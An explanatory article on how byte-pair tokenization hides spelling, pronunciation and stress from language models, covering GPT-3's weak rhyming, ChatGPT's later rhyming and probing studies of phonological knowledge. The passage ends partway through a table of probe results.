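# How tokenization hides language model abilities: rhyme, meter, spelling and arithmetic

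## What does a language model see when it reads a word?

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token and adding it. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before it reaches the model. The model receives each token as a single number, so it gets a sequence of numbers where people see text, as the documentation of OpenAI's tokenizer explains (Jain, 2026, *tiktoken 0.14.0*).

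Many people blame this arrangement for a range of failures. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could explain what a rhyme is and then write couplets that did not rhyme, and models released over the next few years miscounted the letters in common words and got simple sums wrong. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), a written version of a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, attributes failures in spelling, string reversal and arithmetic to tokenization, but does not test this claim. Other explanations are possible. The training text may contain too little about how words sound, a model may be bad at counting anything, or it may have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it when it writes. Weighing these explanations requires knowing exactly what information reaches the model.

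### Building a vocabulary

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a procedure introduced in 1994 to compress data. It was brought to language through machine translation. Translation systems had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle a word outside it. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) looked at 100 rare words from German training text and found that 56 were compounds, 21 were names, and most of the 100 could be translated piece by piece. So they kept frequent words whole and used BPE to build rare ones from smaller parts.

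The procedure builds a vocabulary purely by counting, starting with single characters. It finds the pair of adjacent symbols that occurs most often, joins that pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a corpus of five words: "pun" occurs 12 times, "hug" 10, "pug" and "hugs" 5 each, and "bun" 4. The pair "u" and "g" occurs 20 times across "hug", "pug" and "hugs", more than any other pair, so "ug" becomes the first new token. The lesson stops after three merges, and the last row below continues by the same rule.

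| Merge | Occurrences | hug | pug | pun | bun | hugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | h u g | p u g | p u n | b u n | h u g s |
| u + g | 20 | h ug | p ug | p u n | b u n | h ug s |
| u + n | 16 | h ug | p ug | p un | b un | h ug s |
| h + ug | 15 | hug | p ug | p un | b un | hug s |
| p + un | 12 | hug | p ug | pun | b un | hug s |

After two merges, "hug" and "pug" share the token "ug", which happens to be the part that rhymes. The third merge turns "hug" into a single token because it is frequent, while "pug" stays in two pieces, so the rhyming pair no longer shares a token. The fourth merge does the same to "pun" and "bun". BPE chooses merges by frequency alone, so the more common a word is, the sooner its ending is merged into a single token, and verse mostly uses common words.

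A real vocabulary comes from running the same loop for longer on far more text, with two refinements. The first deals with missing characters. In the toy example, "mug" can't be fully encoded because "m" never occurred in the corpus. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, avoids this by starting from bytes, the units in which computers store text (one byte for an English letter, up to four for other characters). There are only 256 possible bytes, and any text can be written with them. The second refinement is that tokenizers usually cut the text at spaces before merging and allow no merge across a cut (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025, *SuperBPE*). An English token is therefore at most one word, usually with the preceding space attached. GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens. Vocabularies have since grown to 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 250,000 for Google's Gemma (Liu and colleagues, 2025).

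### From text to numbers and back

GPT-2's tokenizer splits the word "Tokenization" into "Token" and "ization" and passes the model two numbers, 30642 and 1634. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that the model uses in place of the text. The network's layers then combine each embedding with those of the tokens before it, and the last layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

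One such run through the network is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. A sentence of twenty tokens takes twenty passes, each with all the text so far as its input. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, can therefore change what the model is able to do. For example, once the model has spelled out a word letter by letter, those letters are part of the input to every later pass.

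The same word can split into different tokens depending on its capitalization and whether a space comes before it. In *bpe blues*, the blogger nostalgebraist shows how GPT-2's tokenizer handles "farther". In the middle of a sentence, in lower case and after a space, it is one token, number 18485. At the start of a sentence, the capital letter turns it into three: "F" with the space before it (376), "art" (433) and "her" (372). At the start of a paragraph, where no space comes before the word, the first token is "F" without a space (37). In lower case without a space, the first token is "f" (69). The parts "art" and "her" have nothing to do with the meaning of "farther", and the cut between them splits "th", which spells a single sound.

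A word that stays whole can also have more than one token number. "Example" is 17934 after a space and 16281 without one. Nostalgebraist argues that GPT-2's vocabulary in effect contains several copies of English, and that the model has to learn from usage, one word at a time, that they are the same language. GPT-2's tokenizer treats numbers just as arbitrarily, keeping 127 whole but cutting 677 in two. Later tokenizers have different vocabularies, so they split text differently.

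Jain describes BPE as "reversible and lossless", and running the tokenizer backwards over 376, 433 and 372 does return "Farther" with its capital and its space. Yet Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Bolmo* that tokenization loses the information about the characters within each token. The two statements are compatible because the first describes the tokenizer and the second describes what reaches the model. The tokenizer, which sits outside the model, holds the list that pairs 18485 with a space and seven letters. The model receives only the number 18485, which reflects roughly how early in the merging the token was created, and the letters cannot be calculated from it.

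Whatever a model knows about the spelling of "farther" must therefore come from other text. There is plenty of it, including dictionaries, spelling lessons, misprints and variant splits, since "F", "art", "her" appears in much the same contexts as token 18485. A model has to learn a token's spelling, much as it has to learn that Paris is in France. Minixhofer and colleagues cite evidence that models learn the characters of their tokens indirectly but still fall short on tasks that require them.

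### Letters, sounds and stress

Seeing every letter would not be enough for a model to identify rhymes reliably, because English spelling only partly records sounds. A phoneme is a unit of speech sound that distinguishes words, such as the first sound of "cat". *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) uses a pronouncing dictionary that represents English with 39 phonemes and writes "cat" as K AE T. The International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) is the standard notation for speech sounds across languages. Two words form a perfect rhyme if they share their stressed vowel and every sound after it, however they are spelled. A program that compared only final letters would therefore misjudge both "night" and "kite", which rhyme, and "cough" and "tough", which share their last four letters but don't rhyme.

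Spelling can also reveal a rhyme, so Liao and Shi excluded pairs such as "procrastination" and "verification" from their test. The test used a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some piece of information in a model's internal activity. They gave a model pairs of words and trained the classifier to tell from the numbers the model computed internally whether the words rhymed. They also trained the same kind of classifier on random numbers to see what guessing would score. Because a probe doesn't rely on the model's written answers, it can detect information that those answers never show.

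Stress is even less visible to a model, because English spelling hardly marks it. The noun "record" is stressed on the first syllable and the verb on the second, but both are spelled the same. Even a byte-level model, which reads text one byte at a time, receives the same six bytes for both and can only tell them apart from the rest of the sentence.

English verse depends on stress, which spelling does not mark. Meter is the regular pattern of syllables in a poem, in English a pattern of stressed and unstressed ones, and scansion is the marking of that pattern in a line. "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" scans as five pairs, each an unstressed syllable followed by a stressed one. To scan it, a reader has to know that "compare" is stressed on its second syllable and "summer" on its first. Rhyme also depends on stress because it is defined by the stressed vowel, so the verb "record"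 rhymes with "afford" but the noun does not.

Tokens hide letters, letters hide some of the sounds, and spelling leaves out stress. These problems affect different tasks, which limits what an experiment can prove. Counting the letters in a word involves only the first problem. If a model miscounts, but counts correctly when someone types the word with spaces between its letters, the tokens are a plausible cause. Giving the model the same content in another form, as this does, is called re-encoding. A hidden ability is one whose components a model has, but which the form of its input or output keeps from showing. Adding spaces is less informative for rhyme, because "cough" and "tough" still look just as much alike. A phonetic transcription shows the sounds, and also the stress if it includes stress marks, but it only helps a model that has learned to read transcriptions.

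The layers describe the model's input, not its knowledge. A model can in principle learn the stress of "summer" from dictionaries or verse, just as it can learn the spelling of a token. How much models do learn this way has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be deduced from how tokenization works.

### Why developers use subword tokens anyway

Feeding a model raw bytes would remove the first layer of hiding. The main objection is that it would take much more computation. According to Jain, a token averages about 4 bytes. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) gives about 4.57 bytes per token for English text with the tokenizer of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, against 1.01 for a tokenizer that works in single characters. A standard model spends the same amount of computation on each token it reads, as Minixhofer and colleagues note, so the same page takes at least four times as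 much computation in bytes. The increase is larger for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to all the earlier ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so four times as many tokens make about sixteen times as many pairs. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. GPT-2's limit was 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters of English. A limit of 1,024 bytes would hold fewer than 200 words.

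Saving computation may not be the only reason to use subword tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) investigated why models with subword tokens do better than byte-level ones. They took a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and gave it the features of subword tokens one at a time. In one run, they packed the bytes into groups of four for the first 50,000 training steps, so the model processed four times as much text with the same computation. After returning to single bytes, it soon overtook a model trained on single bytes throughout.

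Marking where subwords begin and end also helped. Part of that gain comes from leaked information, because knowing where a token ends helps the model predict the next character (a space, for instance, only ever follows the end of a token). But marks at the beginnings of tokens leak nothing, and training with them improved the model even when the test text had no marks, which suggests that subwords reflect real structure in the language. A larger embedding table helped only slightly, and predicting whole subwords made the model worse. Gigant and colleagues used one modest scale and short training runs, so these effects could rank differently in a large model.

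A bigger vocabulary can shorten text only so much if tokens stop at spaces. Liu and colleagues found that BPE reaches 4.45 bytes per token with a vocabulary of 200,000 and could never exceed 4.68, the average length of a word in their test text. Beyond a certain size, a bigger vocabulary shortens the text very little and mostly turns rarer and rarer words into single tokens. Their own tokenizer lets tokens cross spaces, so a phrase like "by the way" can be one token. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on these longer tokens beat a matching model trained on ordinary ones on 25 of 30 tests. The two did about equally well on CUTE, a set of letter-level tasks, scoring 32.6% and 31.3%. Both scores are low, so perhaps the longer tokens did no harm there because neither model knew much about letters.

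The leading developers have kept to subword tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues, who build byte-level models themselves, wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on them exclusively. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic had changed the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7. The new tokenizer often cuts text more finely, producing 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. OpenAI released a new version of its BPE software in August. In November, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) still described tokenization as a fundamental component of modern language models.

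## Why could GPT-3 explain rhyme but not rhyme well?

In 2019 the writer Gwern Branwen began to worry that tokenization was harming GPT-2's poetry and arithmetic, but GPT-2 did so many things badly that its poor rhymes were weak evidence. GPT-3 was a more useful test because most of its writing was much better. It had 175 billion parameters, 116 times as many as GPT-2. Branwen got early access to it in June 2020 and tried it on poems, parodies, puns and dialogues. Branwen used to read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth picking, but needed to read only about five of GPT-3's.

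Rhymes, puns, anagrams and acrostics (poems in which the first letters of the lines spell a word) had improved much less. Yet GPT-3 could define all of these and discuss them sensibly. When Branwen asked for a pun, it wrote something structured like a pun, but the crucial word didn't sound like the word it was playing on. GPT-3 showed a similar pattern on questions from the quiz company Water Cooler Trivia, doing well on vocabulary and worst on the two categories full of wordplay.

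### The argument and the first evidence

Branwen blamed GPT-3's poor rhyming on its tokenizer. Two words that rhyme can have unrelated token numbers, so the model can't compare how the words end. It can only learn which tokens tend to end nearby lines of verse. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 had to memorize its rhymes pair by pair. It could explain rhyme without memorizing these pairs, because explanations are ordinary prose and the training text contains plenty of them.

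The best evidence comes from trials that changed how the text was encoded. GPT-3 got considerably better at anagrams when Branwen put spaces between the letters, which gives each letter the same token in the scrambled word and in the answer. This helped even though it made the input about three times as long. GPT-3 also failed at acrostics in normal spelling but succeeded once the prompt exposed the relevant letters. Other users found that commas in long numbers helped with arithmetic. These trials were informal, but the comparison is good because only the form of the content changed.

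To improve GPT-3's rhyming, Branwen tried putting the rhyme words in IPA at the beginnings, middles and ends of lines, as well as using spaced letters and other phonetic spellings. GPT-3 knew the IPA for more English words than Branwen had expected, but no format brought the kind of improvement seen with anagrams.

This failure is hard to interpret, since spaced letters don't show sounds and GPT-3 may have read too little IPA to use it in writing verse. Branwen later compared re-encoding to eye surgery on someone blind from birth, who doesn't see normally right away. That is a fair point, but the hypothesis becomes hard to refute if successful re-encodings support it and failed ones don't count against it. In 2020 there was direct evidence that tokens caused GPT-3's trouble with letters, but Branwen extended that explanation to rhyme by analogy.

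Branwen also pointed to Wang and colleagues (2021), who trained GPT-2 further on more than 2,000 limericks. It still couldn't write one without a rhyming dictionary and extra machinery to force the rhymes. Its lines were too long, didn't rhyme and often made no sense, and when it did produce a proper limerick, it had memorized it from the training set. Tokenization could explain the failure to rhyme, but so could a shortage of data. Three of a limerick's lines share one rhyme and the other two share another, which makes four rhyming pairs. Two thousand limericks therefore contain about 8,000 pairs, which isn't much to learn the sounds of English from. Tokenization also doesn't explain why the lines made no sense. According to *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle the sounds of Chinese, researchers found in 2021 that recurrent networks, an older design, struggled with rhyme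 and alliteration too.

### How much does a model have to memorize?

The weakest step in Branwen's argument is the idea that a model must learn rhymes pair by pair. A family of 100 rhyming words, including "day", "weigh" and "obey", contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If each pair were a separate fact, the hundredth word alone would add 99 facts, and learning the rhymes in a large vocabulary would be hopeless.

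Perfect rhyme sorts words into classes. If "day" rhymes with "weigh" and "weigh" rhymes with "obey", then "day" rhymes with "obey". For 100 words that all rhyme with each other, a model only has to learn 100 facts, one for each word's class, and all 4,950 rhyming pairs follow from them. In 2024 Branwen was still arguing that a model learns nothing about one rhyming pair by memorizing another. This is true of "day/weigh" and "moon/June", which have no word in common. But pairs within a class can share words, and 99 well-chosen pairs are enough to connect all 100 words.

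The gap widens because the same word can have several tokens. If each of the 100 words has three, the number of pairs rises to 44,850, while the number of class labels rises only to 300. Across GPT-2's whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 1.26 billion pairs but only 50,257 labels, and a token's embedding is a natural place to store its label. (The real bookkeeping is messier, since many tokens are only parts of words.)

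A model can learn which words rhyme from rhymed verse, though poets also use half-rhymes, and some old rhymes no longer work in modern pronunciation. Verse also gives little evidence about words that rarely end a line. Someone who sees letters can guess at first sight that "blight" rhymes with "night". A model that receives each word as a single number needs training text that shows how "blight" sounds, such as a poem or a pronunciation guide. So tokenization should make rhyme slow to learn and patchy, though not impossible, with the worst results on rare and invented words.

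### Three predictions

Based on this hypothesis, Branwen predicted that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, that larger models would do only slightly better, and that rhyme would never show the kind of breakthrough that other abilities had.

The prediction about prompts came true. Many users tried to make GPT-3 rhyme, some to prove Branwen wrong. GPT-3 produced common rhymes that it had probably memorized, but failed when users asked for new rhymes or chose the words themselves. This supports the tokenization account only weakly, because a model trained on too little verse would have failed in the same way.

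The prediction of no breakthrough held for about two years, until OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a new version of GPT-3, on November 28, 2022. *OpenAI upgrades GPT-3, stunning with rhyming poetry and lyrics* (l33tdawg, 2022), relayed from the news site Ars Technica, reports that people almost immediately found it could write rhyming songs, limericks and poems at a level GPT-3 had not reached before. One user got a short rhyming poem about the theory of relativity, and another had the model rewrite it in the style of Keats. ChatGPT followed two days later, and Branwen was surprised that it produced long stretches of flawless rhyme, and not only with the obvious pairs.

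Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said he did not know why rhyme had suddenly started working. He also denied that OpenAI had added rhyming dictionaries or IPA text to the training data, or changed the tokenizer. If that is right, a model can rhyme fluently using the same tokens that Branwen had blamed, and the strong form of the hypothesis, that tokens rule out fluent rhyme, was wrong.

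In December 2022 the computer scientist Tom Goldstein posted ChatGPT conversations that looked impossible for a model with a tokenizer, along with a task that it almost always got wrong. One person who replied to Goldstein (2022) had noticed that ChatGPT struggled with words whose endings can be pronounced in more than one way. Another suggested that its training text must have included rhyme-finding websites. Both remarks are anecdotes, but they are consistent with each other, because a model that had learned rhymes from lists and spelling patterns would make mistakes on those words.

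Branwen didn't accept that ChatGPT had learned to rhyme in general. Its poems were nearly all alike, with four-line stanzas, very regular lines and a cheerful tone. When Branwen asked it several times to explain a new pun, it gave six different wrong explanations. Branwen concluded that ChatGPT had memorized more rhymes than anyone expected and kept to the ones it knew. Another user tested it on unusual words and found that it rhymed many correctly, with a few odd mistakes. Branwen replied that this test was too easy because the model could still choose its own answer. A harder test is to pick two words and ask whether they rhyme, or to use words nobody has seen before.

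The prediction about scale was the least accurate. Early results supported it, since DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, couldn't write rhyming poetry either. But larger models learned a lot about their tokens. Google's smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, could spell as few as 32% of words, while the largest, with 540 billion, could spell 89%. Citing these figures in 2024, Branwen conceded that memorization and scale can help a lot, but added that the ability was fragile and that GPT-4 still failed with made-up words.

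However, size can't fully explain why GPT-3 rhymed poorly, because far smaller models now rhyme a wide range of words. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) used a pronouncing dictionary to find rhymes among the line endings of poems by openly available models, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of GPT-3's number, rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs. The highest counts were 6,929 words for OLMo 3.1 32B and 20,077 pairs for Gemma 3 27B.

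On average, each of Qwen3 4B's rhyming words appeared with about five different partners. That is more variety than a stock of fixed pairs like "moon/June" would give, and is what we would expect if the model had learned classes of rhyming words. It isn't proof, because a model can memorize 10,000 pairs, and some of the rhymes may be accidental. The figures also measure the range of a model's rhymes but not its accuracy, because they leave out failed attempts.

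### Why did ChatGPT rhyme when told not to?

By 2023 users had the opposite complaint, that models rhymed too much. Two days after GPT-4 came out in March, Ladish (2023) reported that it kept rhyming even when told not to, and that it gave bizarre justifications when asked to show its work. OpenAI's chat models also tended to rhyme when imitating Walt Whitman, who rarely did. Even with 17 of Whitman's poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the imitations avoided rhyme and regular stanzas.

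Ladish got around the problem by having GPT-4 first list words that didn't rhyme, then write a poem with one of those words at the end of each line. GPT-3.5 couldn't do this. The method doesn't require much knowledge of sound, since most words picked at random don't rhyme, but it shows that GPT-4 could follow the instruction when the task was split into steps. One person replied that asking for "free verse" seemed to work as well, so the word "poem" itself seems to have triggered the rhyming.

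The most likely cause is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes how the training method changed just as the rhymes appeared. The previous version, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated samples of model output. For text-davinci-003, OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answers human graders would prefer, then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model rated highly. Branwen had seen only a little unconvincing rhyme from the earlier version. The two versions appear to share the same underlying model, so preference training explains the improvement better than extra data does.

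Branwen argues that graders favor rhyming poems because anyone who reads English can tell whether a poem rhymes, while unrhymed verse is much harder to judge. In this account, the training scores each answer separately and gives no credit for variety, so the language model gets the same reward for its hundredth cheerful ballad as for its first and converges on the kind of poem that scores reliably. *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen's later summary, treats the refusal to write unrhymed poetry as one case of a general loss of variety after preference training. Porter and Machery (2024), cited in *Phun-Bench*, offer some support for the assumption about graders, having found that people rated GPT-3.5's poems above human ones for qualities such as rhythm.

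A simpler explanation, from one of the replies to Ladish, is that most poems in the training data rhyme. Glaser (2025) developed this argument in *TrochAIc*. Language models rhymed incessantly even when asked not to, and Glaser argued that a combination of digitization, copyright, literary history and the choice of training tasks made them sound like uninventive poets of the 1890s. This probably explains what kind of rhymed verse they write, but not why they can't stop, because models without preference training were trained on much the same poems and wrote unrhymed ones easily. Branwen gave GPT-4 and one of these older-style models the same request for an unrhymed poem about pizza. The older-style model's poem was bad but didn't rhyme, while GPT-4's rhymed throughout.

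Early users of Claude, Anthropic's model, saw much less of this sameness in its poems. Anthropic had trained it partly on feedback from an AI guided by written principles, and Branwen noted that such principles give no reason to prefer rhyme. These are only users' impressions, but they suggest that the compulsion to rhyme came from the feedback and not from tokenization, since Claude also uses a tokenizer. In 2024 Branwen estimated that ChatGPT had gone from never obeying requests for unrhymed verse to obeying them nearly half the time.

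Preference training can't account for everything, because it strengthens what a model already does at least occasionally. The knowledge of which words rhyme must have come mostly from the earlier training on text. The model underlying text-davinci-003 was newer than the GPT-3 of 2020, and today's small models were trained on far more text than either. The additional text probably taught the models which words rhyme, and preference training made them use rhyme constantly.

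### Writing rhymes and recognizing them

By 2026, researchers took it for granted that language models could write rhymed verse, and Branwen's complaints were no longer about rhyme. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro described a human poem as having a real subject but weak writing, and Branwen challenged it to do better under strict formal rules. It wrote a sonnet, an alliterative version and a poem in two parallel columns, then revised them using scansion and criticism from other models. *Human Perception at a Red Light* judges the rewrites better than the original, with improved cadence, imagery and endings, but describes most of the gains as local.

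Models do less well with rhymes that someone else has chosen. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) asked several models to mark which lines rhyme in poems in seven languages and compared their answers with those of human annotators. Claude did best of the models in Czech, French, Russian and Slovenian, but no model came close to RhymeTagger, a program made for the task, in any language. In one ballad, only the second and fourth lines of each stanza rhymed, but a model treated the lines as couplets and paired words that don't rhyme. It apparently followed the most familiar pattern and ignored the sounds.

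Branwen described this weakness in ChatGPT. A model can avoid words whose rhymes it doesn't know when it writes a poem, but not when it reads someone else's. It can therefore rhyme well in its own verse and still not know the rhymes for many words.

The gaps look wider in Modern Greek. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) tested how well eight models could identify the exact type of each rhyme in 40 poems, using four prompting methods. Claude 4.5 scored highest, at 53.8%, when the prompt included reference material and let it reason step by step. Llama 3.1 averaged 8.8% with 8 billion parameters and only 16.2% with 70 billion. Most models scored below 22% on rhymes stressed on the third syllable from the end, and none fully identified a mosaic rhyme, in which one side of the rhyme spans more than one word.

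Greek spelling is a fairly reliable guide to pronunciation, and it marks the stressed vowel with an accent, so a reader who sees the letters has most of what this task requires. Spelling is therefore a less likely explanation for the low scores than it would be in English. The cause could be tokens that hide the letters, or a shortage of Greek in the training data. The test also requires models to know the technical categories of Greek rhyme, so a model could recognize that two words rhyme and still give the rhyme the wrong name.

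## How much does a text-only model know about how words sound?

*PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) directly tested how much six models had learned about pronunciation from text. It gave them three tasks in English: listing five rhymes for a word, writing a word's pronunciation in IPA, and counting the syllables in a sentence. The table shows the best model on each task.

| Task | Best model | Score | Comparison |
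|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes for common words | GPT-4 | 69.1% | 86.4% (people) |
| Rhymes for rare words | GPT-4 | 46.1% | 60.4% (people) |
| Pronunciation of common words | Claude 3 Sonnet | 52.7% | 62.4% (pronunciation software) |
| Pronunciation of rare words | Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2% | 52.8% (pronunciation software) |
| Syllables in a sentence | Claude 3 Sonnet | 55.3% | 90.0% (one person) |

Newer models have long since replaced all six that were tested. The scores were also uneven across tasks. GPT-4 nearly matched Claude 3 Sonnet on pronunciation but counted the syllables correctly in only 23.3% of sentences. The three open models scored below 12.1% on syllable counting, which is the accuracy you get by counting the vowel letters.

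Suvarna and colleagues also looked for an effect of tokenization. Among common words, GPT-4 gave the right pronunciation for 58.0% of those that OpenAI's tokenizer keeps whole and 49.2% of those it splits. Claude 3 Sonnet, which doesn't use OpenAI's tokenizer, had a gap twice as large on the same two groups (64.8% against 47.3%). The two tokenizers may well treat many words the same way, but the gap could have little to do with splitting, because BPE keeps frequent words whole and frequent words are easier for any model.

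### Probing for rhyme

Wrong answers don't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it, so Liao and Shi turned the three tasks into probes. Their rhyme set has 200 pairs of words that rhyme but differ in their last three letters, and 200 pairs that don't rhyme.

As a model reads a pair, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Liao and Shi used the last token's list to train a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Such a simple classifier can learn little about English pronunciation by itself, so a good score should mean that the information was already in the model. They trained the classifier on 80% of the pairs, tested it on the rest and averaged ten runs. They did this at six depths, from the embeddings (0%) to the last layer (100%).

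They then repeated the experiment with slashes between the letters, so that each letter became a separate token. "Boy", for example, became five tokens (b, /, o, / and y). They also tested ByT5, a family of byte-level models. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Input | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | normal | 63.4 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
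| GPT-2 | 124 million | slashes | 71.7 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | normal | 72.5 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | slashes | 56.3 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| ByT5-small | 300 million | bytes | 45.5 | 75.5 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| ByT5-base | 580 million | bytes | 45.5 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 66.3 |
| Random numbers | | | 48.8 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

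With normal text, every model scores higher than the random numbers, which stay near the 50% expected from guessing. So the models contain some information that separates rhymes from non-rhymes. In Llama 3.1, this information is easiest to read a fifth of the way through the network and harder at the end, where the model predicts its next token.

However, the 0% column suggests a problem with the test. At 0%, the network hasn't yet combined the last token's embedding with anything earlier in the text, so the embedding can't show whether the second word rhymes with the first. Yet the classifier was right 72.5% of the time for Llama 3.1, so it must have used some other difference between the words in the two sets. One possibility is length, since rhymes with different spellings are often short words like "night" and "kite". The random numbers can't reveal this problem because they contain no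 information about either word.

A fairer baseline for Llama 3.1 is therefore about 72%, not 50%, so its best score of 79.8% is much less impressive. GPT-2 rises only from 63.4% to 66.2%, so there is very little evidence that it compares the sounds of the two words.

### What do the letters add?

Separating the letters with slashes raised GPT-2's accuracy from 66.2% to 79.1% at 60% depth, and Llama 3.1's from 79.8% to 85.1% at 20% depth. GPT-neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, went from 72.4% to 83.9% at 40% depth. Commas and dots worked about as well, so the gain comes from the separation, not the particular symbol.

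Part of GPT-2's gain is probably spurious. With slashes it already scores 71.7% at 0%, where the only information is the last letter and its position. GPT-2 adds a code for position to each embedding, and once every letter is a token, the last letter's position gives the combined length of the two words. Llama 3.1 doesn't add position at that stage, and its score at 0% falls to 56.3%, about what the classifier might get from the last letter alone. Llama's rise to 85.1% is better evidence, because it is well above the 72.5% the classifier could get from the second word alone.

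ByT5 provides the strongest evidence that letters matter. At its best layer, ByT5-small does as well as Llama 3.1 does with normal text, with less than a twenty-fifth as many parameters. It also starts at chance, as expected, because a single byte carries almost no information about a word. The comparison isn't controlled, because ByT5 has a different design and different training data, and its later layers can also compute word length from bytes. But Liao and Shi found nothing similar among small models that use subword tokens. BERT, an older model with 110 million parameters, reached 71.0%.

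Letters help a model with rhyme even when the rhyming words have differently spelled endings, because English spelling is irregular but far from random. For example, "-ight" is nearly always pronounced the same way, and so is "-ite" in short words. A model that receives the letters can apply such rules to words whose pronunciation it never learned.

The same rules can also mislead a model. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 marked the rhymes in English poems. They often missed rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days". They also grouped words like "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" as rhymes, though these share only a final "e". To make this second mistake, models that read subword tokens must have learned how those tokens are spelled, but they either didn't know how the words sound or didn't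 use that knowledge.

### Sounds in the embeddings

A model can also store pronunciation directly with a token, without working it out from the spelling. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) tested this in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They used the embeddings of single-token words to train a probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes each word contains. The probe got the phonemes right for about 96% of the words, compared with 42% when they replaced the embeddings with random numbers.

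The 42% score from random numbers is high, either because the probe memorized some of the words or because common phonemes are easy to guess. The 96% score therefore partly reflects the probe. But the gap between the two scores is still large, which shows that the model can associate a token with sounds even though the token's number is arbitrary.

The set of phonemes in a word doesn't fully determine how it sounds. "Cat", "tack" and "act" contain the same three phonemes in different orders, and no two of them rhyme. To recognize a rhyme, a model also needs the order of the sounds and the position of the stress.

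Another weakness of probes is that they can find information the model never uses. McLaughlin and colleagues dealt with this by changing the embeddings. Their probe gave them a direction for each phoneme in the model's 2,048-dimensional embedding space. They asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet", but replaced the word's embedding E with E + c(μ − ξ), where ξ is the direction for the vowel in "leet", μ is the direction for the vowel in "let" and c is the strength of the change. As they increased c, the model's suggestions tended to switch to words with the new vowel. So the model uses this information to produce rhymes, at least for single-token words in a simple prompt.

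### Syllables that cross token boundaries

Liao and Shi argue that a token can start or end in the middle of a syllable, a different problem from the one with rhyme, where a token can hide the sounds inside it. To measure this mismatch, they defined the syllabification-tokenization alignment distance (STAD), which compares where a tokenizer cuts a word with where its syllables divide.

A word of n + 1 letters has n gaps between letters. For gap i, let b be 1 if the tokenizer cuts there and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the same for syllables. The distance is the share of gaps where the two disagree:

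STAD = (|b₁ − c₁| + |b₂ − c₂| + … + |bₙ − cₙ|) / n

Llama 3's tokenizer splits "musical" into "mus" and "ical", while its syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal".

| Gap after | m | mu | mus | musi | music | musica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token cut (b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Syllable break (c) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the six gaps disagree, so the distance is 3/6 = 0.5.

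For each model, Liao and Shi then took 1,000 aligned words, with a distance of exactly 0, and 1,000 misaligned ones, with a distance above 0.25. They trained probes to predict each word's syllable count and phonemes. The scores below are R² values at 40% depth. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Syllables, aligned | Syllables, misaligned | Phonemes, aligned | Phonemes, misaligned |
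|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.980 | 0.732 | 0.232 | 0.146 |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 0.967 | 0.758 | 0.211 | 0.111 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.913 | 0.804 | 0.301 | 0.283 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.939 | 0.789 | 0.321 | 0.285 |

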